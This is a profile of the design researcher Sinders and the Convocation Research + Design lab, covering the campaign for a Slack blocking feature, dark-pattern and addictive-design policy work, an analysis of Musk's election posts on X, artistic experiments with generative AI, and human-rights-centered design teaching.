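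In March 2021 Slack let its users send direct messages to people at other companies. Morris (2021) reported in *Slack users can now message anyone they please on the platform* that critics quickly noticed harassers could put abuse in the email invitations, and that Slack announced changes the same day. The Slate article says that Slack "pulled the feature", but Mozilla's *Tell Slack*, a petition for a block button, says the company revamped it. The petition says this happened "earlier this year", so Mozilla had probably joined Sinders's campaign by the end of 2021.

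The largest push came in May 2023, when Mozilla and the digital rights group Fight for the Future launched petitions, with Sinders among their partners, and protested outside Slack's headquarters with a mobile billboard. The petitions collected 31,434 signatures. Ninety-six organizations also wrote to Slack asking for a blocking feature and optional end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Slack from reading messages. According to Mozilla's *Slack Takes an Important Step to Block Abuse*, Slack announced on 5 July that users would soon be able to hide another member's messages.

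Slack's *New Hide Person feature gives you more control over your interactions* (2023) compares the feature to "a powerful mute button". The feature hides another person's name, profile and messages and silences their notifications. The hidden person doesn't find out and can keep writing, and the user can still open the hidden messages. This arrangement may suit someone who needs to keep evidence or can't avoid working with a harasser. Sinders welcomed the feature but said it was "still not enough" for many cases of harassment, and wanted victims to be able to block all communication from an individual, including in shared channels.

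The timing suggests the campaign had some effect, since Slack had resisted the idea in 2019 and gave way within about two months of the protests. But Slack credited "user research and customer feedback" and, according to Fight for the Future, had been unwilling to engage with the organizations. The file name of a screenshot on Slack's help page for the feature is dated 31 May 2023. If the date is right, Slack had at least a mock-up in the same month as the protests and may well have started work before them. So the 2023 campaign probably didn't give Slack the idea, though it may have hurried the announcement. Sinders had been making requests for almost four years, and those could have counted as customer feedback.

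## What is Convocation Research + Design, and what does Sinders do now?

Convocation Research + Design is a small lab that studies how technology harms people and what designers, companies and lawmakers could change. Sinders founded it by early 2019, when their biographies already mentioned it, but the exact date is uncertain. The biographies name Sinders as the founder, although CBS News' *The X factor* (2024) calls Sam Smith a co-founder.

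What seem to be older biographies, such as the one at Oxy Arts, describe Convocation as an agency for machine learning, user research and "difficult communication problems". Newer ones describe it as a human rights and design lab. The two descriptions overlap on the group's donation page, *Convocation Research + Design*, which still describes it as an agency but lists human rights first among its subjects. According to the page, Convocation is "hosted at" Superbloom, a design nonprofit, which usually means that the larger organization handles the smaller one's donations and paperwork.

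Funding is a persistent problem. Sinders told Hopkinson that funders follow trends and now see online harassment as an old topic, though people still suffer from it. Because Convocation is small, it can quickly offer training or immediate help. Sinders also warns students against assuming that help has to be new software. Sinders told Snider that after Hurricane Ida, residents needed someone to guide them through the federal disaster agency's forms more than they needed an app.

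### Working by invitation

By 2024, Convocation had always worked with a local organization that connected it to the community. UKAI, a Canadian arts organization, spent a year on surveys and community meetings, heard that its members wanted to learn more about data, and then asked Sinders to help write a toolkit and run workshops, drawing on Feminist Data Set. Sinders would have declined if a funder had proposed the same toolkit and Convocation had brought in UKAI for a small part of it.

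The team first learns how people have been harmed over time and what the law says, then looks for faults in the software. It tests proposed changes with the people it interviewed, or in workshops. When a company calls a change impossible, the team tries to find out whether the software can't do it or an executive has decided against it, because a decision is easier to challenge. One of its requests, as in the Harvard study of journalists, was a way for people to clear abusive mentions on Twitter.

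Policy specialists sometimes object that such settings put the burden on the person under attack. Sinders agrees and calls the settings a short-term solution. But some of Convocation's clients have had to flee their homes, and they can't wait months or years for a platform to reform. Sinders also thinks people deserve control over who can reach them, even on a well-run platform.

The reply is convincing for someone in immediate danger but less so as a plan for platforms, since a company can add a button, leave the harassers alone and say it has dealt with the problem. Convocation therefore also campaigns for more moderators, with better pay, training and support, but companies may take years to agree or may never agree.

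Convocation's security advice is similarly practical. Some people put their phones in the refrigerator for fear that someone is listening. Sinders says this does no harm, but spyware lets someone listen all the time, so the phone needs to be examined. Sinders describes Convocation as abolitionist, meaning opposed to policing, and it doesn't normally recommend going to the police. But it tells stalking victims that a police report could help them in a later court case. It also tells people in Seattle that they can register their address with the police in advance if they fear a hoax call will send a SWAT team there.

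### Harmful design patterns

A harmful design pattern is an interface that confuses or steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull called these "dark patterns" in 2010. A familiar example is a subscription that continues after the customer thinks they have canceled it.

In *Dark Patterns*, a paper for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Rieger and Sinders (2020) explained why such designs spread. Companies show different versions of a page to different users and keep the version that produces the most sales or sign-ups. This testing has made software much easier to use, but a company that measures only sales may keep a page that hides the free option over one that explains it well.

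Rieger and Sinders called a design a dark pattern if it pushes people toward a choice and that choice puts them at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended this. They admitted that both conditions can be hard to judge, because a button may be only partly hidden and users want different things. They regarded many mild cases as acceptable marketing and wanted regulators to pursue designs that seriously hurt large numbers of people or undermine existing laws.

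Their best example of an undermined law was Germany's NetzDG, which from 2017 required large social networks to let users report illegal content. YouTube and Twitter added a button that was easy to find. Facebook put a small gray link at the bottom of its landing page, and users needed four clicks to reach the form. In 2018 YouTube received 214,827 complaints, Twitter 264,816 and Facebook 1,704. A gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain without the difficulty of reaching Facebook's form, though that probably isn't the only cause, since Facebook's users could also report posts in the ordinary way.

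The paper's first recommendation was to enforce existing laws. Data protection, consumer and youth protection authorities should bring cases mainly about design, to set precedents. They should also share a unit of designers, lawyers and technologists, because each authority would need years to build its own. The unit could also advise ministries on new laws before companies decided how to implement them.

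A year later, in *Designing Against Dark Patterns*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, Sinders (2021) looked more closely at how to write such laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires websites to ask before tracking visitors, but many sites asked in a way that favored "yes". In May 2019 the notice on Harper's Bazaar had only an "accept" button. By May 2020 visitors could also refuse, but at first glance there still seemed to be only one choice, because "accept all cookies" was a dark button that stood out from the page, while "cookie settings" was blue text that didn't look like a button.

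Sinders argued that consent sometimes needs an obstacle between a user and a task, although designers usually try to remove them all. In May 2020, readers of Le Monde could scroll past its small cookie notice without choosing anything. By November the notice was in the middle of a grayed-out page, which Sinders considered an improvement because readers had to decide. But refusing took two screens, and the notice didn't make clear what the reader had already chosen.

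Sinders recommended that lawmakers and platforms:

- put privacy settings and reporting tools in prominent places, so that nobody needs a search engine to find them
- use plain language, and slow people down where they need to understand something
- give "yes" and "no" the same size, color and shape
- standardize settings and warning labels across platforms
- update a label when the facts become clear, for example from "disputed" to "factually incorrect"
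- work with designers and with standards groups such as the World Wide Web Consortium

The rule about equal buttons is the strongest of these because an inspector could check it in seconds. It wouldn't be enough alone, since a company could still put a misleading question above identical buttons. Sinders also considered putting sketches of approved screens into the law, but thought that might be too restrictive.

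EU law on manipulative design has since become more explicit. According to Mohanlal (2025), a researcher at the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, both the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, and an older directive on unfair commercial practices prohibit it. Mohanlal still found possible breaches of the DSA on platforms including Facebook, TikTok and Booking.com, and found Shein to be the worst of the shopping sites. This supports Rieger and Sinders's emphasis on enforcement. Another law, the Digital Fairness Act, is supposed to cover addictive design, but campaigners were still calling for it in March 2026.

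In the UK, privacy law applies to some of these designs, and in 2020 the data regulator told online services not to nudge children into weaker privacy settings. In the US, the DETOUR Act, a 2021 bill that mentioned dark patterns, didn't pass. As of May 2024, the Federal Trade Commission was using existing law, particularly against misleading subscriptions. Trzaskowski notes in *Manipulation by design* that the privacy acts of California and Colorado do mention dark patterns. Sinders told Hopkinson that these developments gave them hope, but didn't take credit for the changes.

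### Addictive design

In late 2024 Sinders was planning a small study of addictive design with Romayne Gad el Rab, a psychiatrist who works at a British clinic for gaming addiction. In May 2025 both spoke on a panel organized by Bits of Freedom, which is listed in CPDP's *Designed to Hook*. Their report came out in March 2026. Bits of Freedom commissioned it with a grant from a Dutch fund for the creative industries.

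For *Exploratory study of Addicting Design* (2026), Sinders and Gad el Rab reviewed earlier research, interviewed 12 experts in psychiatry, policy, technology and design, and discussed early findings at a workshop with regulators and health specialists. They focused on adults' use of social media. "Digital addiction" is not a recognized diagnosis, although gaming disorder is. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires impaired control and serious damage to a person's life, normally for at least twelve months.

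The report lists 19 features that may contribute to addiction. Some are well known, such as endless scrolling, notifications, personalized recommendations and unpredictable rewards. Others are good in themselves, such as finding friends or belonging to a community. A misleading unsubscribe button is a harmful design pattern on its own, but addictive design needs several features working together. This makes addictive design harder to regulate, because banning one feature at a time may achieve little and banning the good ones wouldn't make sense.

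The interviewees disagreed about how useful the distinction is. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign network European Digital Rights said it shows why the DSA isn't enough and the EU needs the Digital Fairness Act. Maryant Fernández, formerly of the European consumer organization BEUC, found the boundary unclear and warned that a requirement to prove a real addiction would be very hard to meet.

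Sinders and Gad el Rab want governments to act without waiting for a diagnosis. They recommend more research, stronger rules on autonomy and consent, and money for clinics. They also want platforms to make changes now, such as giving users a "right to not be disturbed". Sinders argues similarly for safety settings, saying that people need help before institutions finish deciding what to do. But in 2024 she told Hopkinson that addiction needs clinical definitions and thresholds, and that finding it hard to put down a phone doesn't qualify.

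The evidence doesn't yet show which features matter. The list comes from earlier papers, and the study didn't test any of the features or combinations on users. The report also cites a European Commission consultation in which 33 percent of consumers said they spent too much time or money on certain sites or apps. This is a good reason to give people more control, but it doesn't show that a third of consumers are addicted.

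### Elon Musk's election posts

Convocation also studies disinformation and the far right. At workshops run by the International Center for Journalists, Sinders met Madeleine Mays of CBS News, and they decided to examine how election misinformation spread on X, formerly Twitter. They focused on its owner, Elon Musk.

CBS News collected more than 48,000 of Musk's posts from the previous four years, with support from Convocation and the journalists' center. It picked out 361 posts about possible fraud in US elections from almost 17,000 posts in 2024 and thousands more that Musk had replied to or reposted. The 361 posts averaged 9.3 million views. CBS's fact-checkers found that 55 percent of Musk's posts on election security were false or misleading, or amplified posts that were. More than half of the election posts were about noncitizens voting or counting toward seats in Congress.

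Convocation analyzed the accounts that Musk replied to or reposted most often on this subject. It found they mainly posted far-right ideas, including the racist "great replacement" theory that nonwhite immigrants are replacing white voters. Smith said these accounts were also moving further right. This analysis is harder to verify than the fact-checking because CBS didn't publish the number of accounts or the definition of "far right".

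Sinders later told Snider that "a significant portion" of Musk's tweets shared misinformation. The published figures support that only for the election posts, where 55 percent of 361 is about 200 posts. Those make up a little over one percent of the year's total, though they reached a very large audience. Convocation also interviewed activists and tried to avoid Musk's posts on its researchers' own accounts, but only blocking him worked.

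### Art and generative AI

By late 2024 Sinders felt the title on their website, "machine learning design researcher", was a little outdated because their work had grown broader, though AI is still a large part of it. In 2025 CPDP listed Sinders as a fellow with BRAID, a British program on responsible AI, at the University of the Arts London.

Sinders distinguishes between building a model for art and prompting a finished one, based on how much control the artist has. Artists who build a model, as Sinders set out to do in Feminist Data Set, choose the data and the training themselves. With a commercial image generator, a company has already made those choices, and artists often can't inspect them. Prompting is still useful, because artists can learn a lot about a finished system by pushing it until it fails.

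The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, a loose network of artists that Eryk Salvaggio founded and Sinders belongs to, does this. In Cybernetic Forests' *The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!)*, Salvaggio explains one of his experiments. An image generator starts with random noise and gradually removes whatever doesn't fit the prompt. Salvaggio asked for an image of noise, so the system had to remove noise and produce it at the same time, and it generated strange abstract shapes.

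In August 2023 Salvaggio, Sinders and Steph Maj Swanson showed videos at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Sinders's work was about climate change and the gap between what a sensor records and what is there. Nearby, hackers were looking for security flaws in large language models. The artists wanted visitors to consider where the models' training data came from, which stereotypes the models repeated and whether the hackers were doing free work for AI companies.

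For Potato Internet, a 2023–24 residency at CultureHub in Los Angeles, Sinders asked what would happen if technology scaled down during the climate crisis. The project imagines an internet of potatoes and mesh networks made from recycled waste. In a mesh network, devices pass data directly to one another.

Sinders's other plans in late 2024 addressed artists' worries about AI. The work with UKAI had become a zine explaining AI to artists. Sinders was also preparing a town hall and workshops with DACS, a British organization for artists' copyright, on the fears and opportunities that generative AI creates. A report responding to a government inquiry was to follow in March 2025. It is unclear whether the zine or the report came out. Sinders spoke at Science Gallery London's *AI and the Arts*, a workshop that included the results of a DACS survey of artists, but this may not have been the planned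 town hall. In 2025 they also joined a Design Museum panel on how AI is changing the creative industries, according to LSE's *Dr Luke McDonagh presents his research on Copyright and AI*.

Sinders also wants a stricter definition of "public interest technology", because OpenAI could claim to fit the current one. Sinders's example of such technology is a pregnancy tracker that protects its users' privacy and meets the needs of a particular community.

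### Teaching

With Natalie Cadranel, Sinders created Human Rights Centered Design, an approach that builds privacy, security and digital rights into an ordinary design process. At a workshop described in Sam Fox School's *Fox Fridays*, students used the approach to design products with communities instead of for them. Sinders also leads a course on it at the design school Elisava.

Sinders thinks this training should start before a designer gets a job. They told Hopkinson that technology companies often put a good designer with no background in online abuse on a safety team. The designer interviews 10 or 15 people, makes beginner's mistakes for a few years and then moves to another team. Sinders would like companies to hire people who already know the subject and to pay small expert organizations to work with them.
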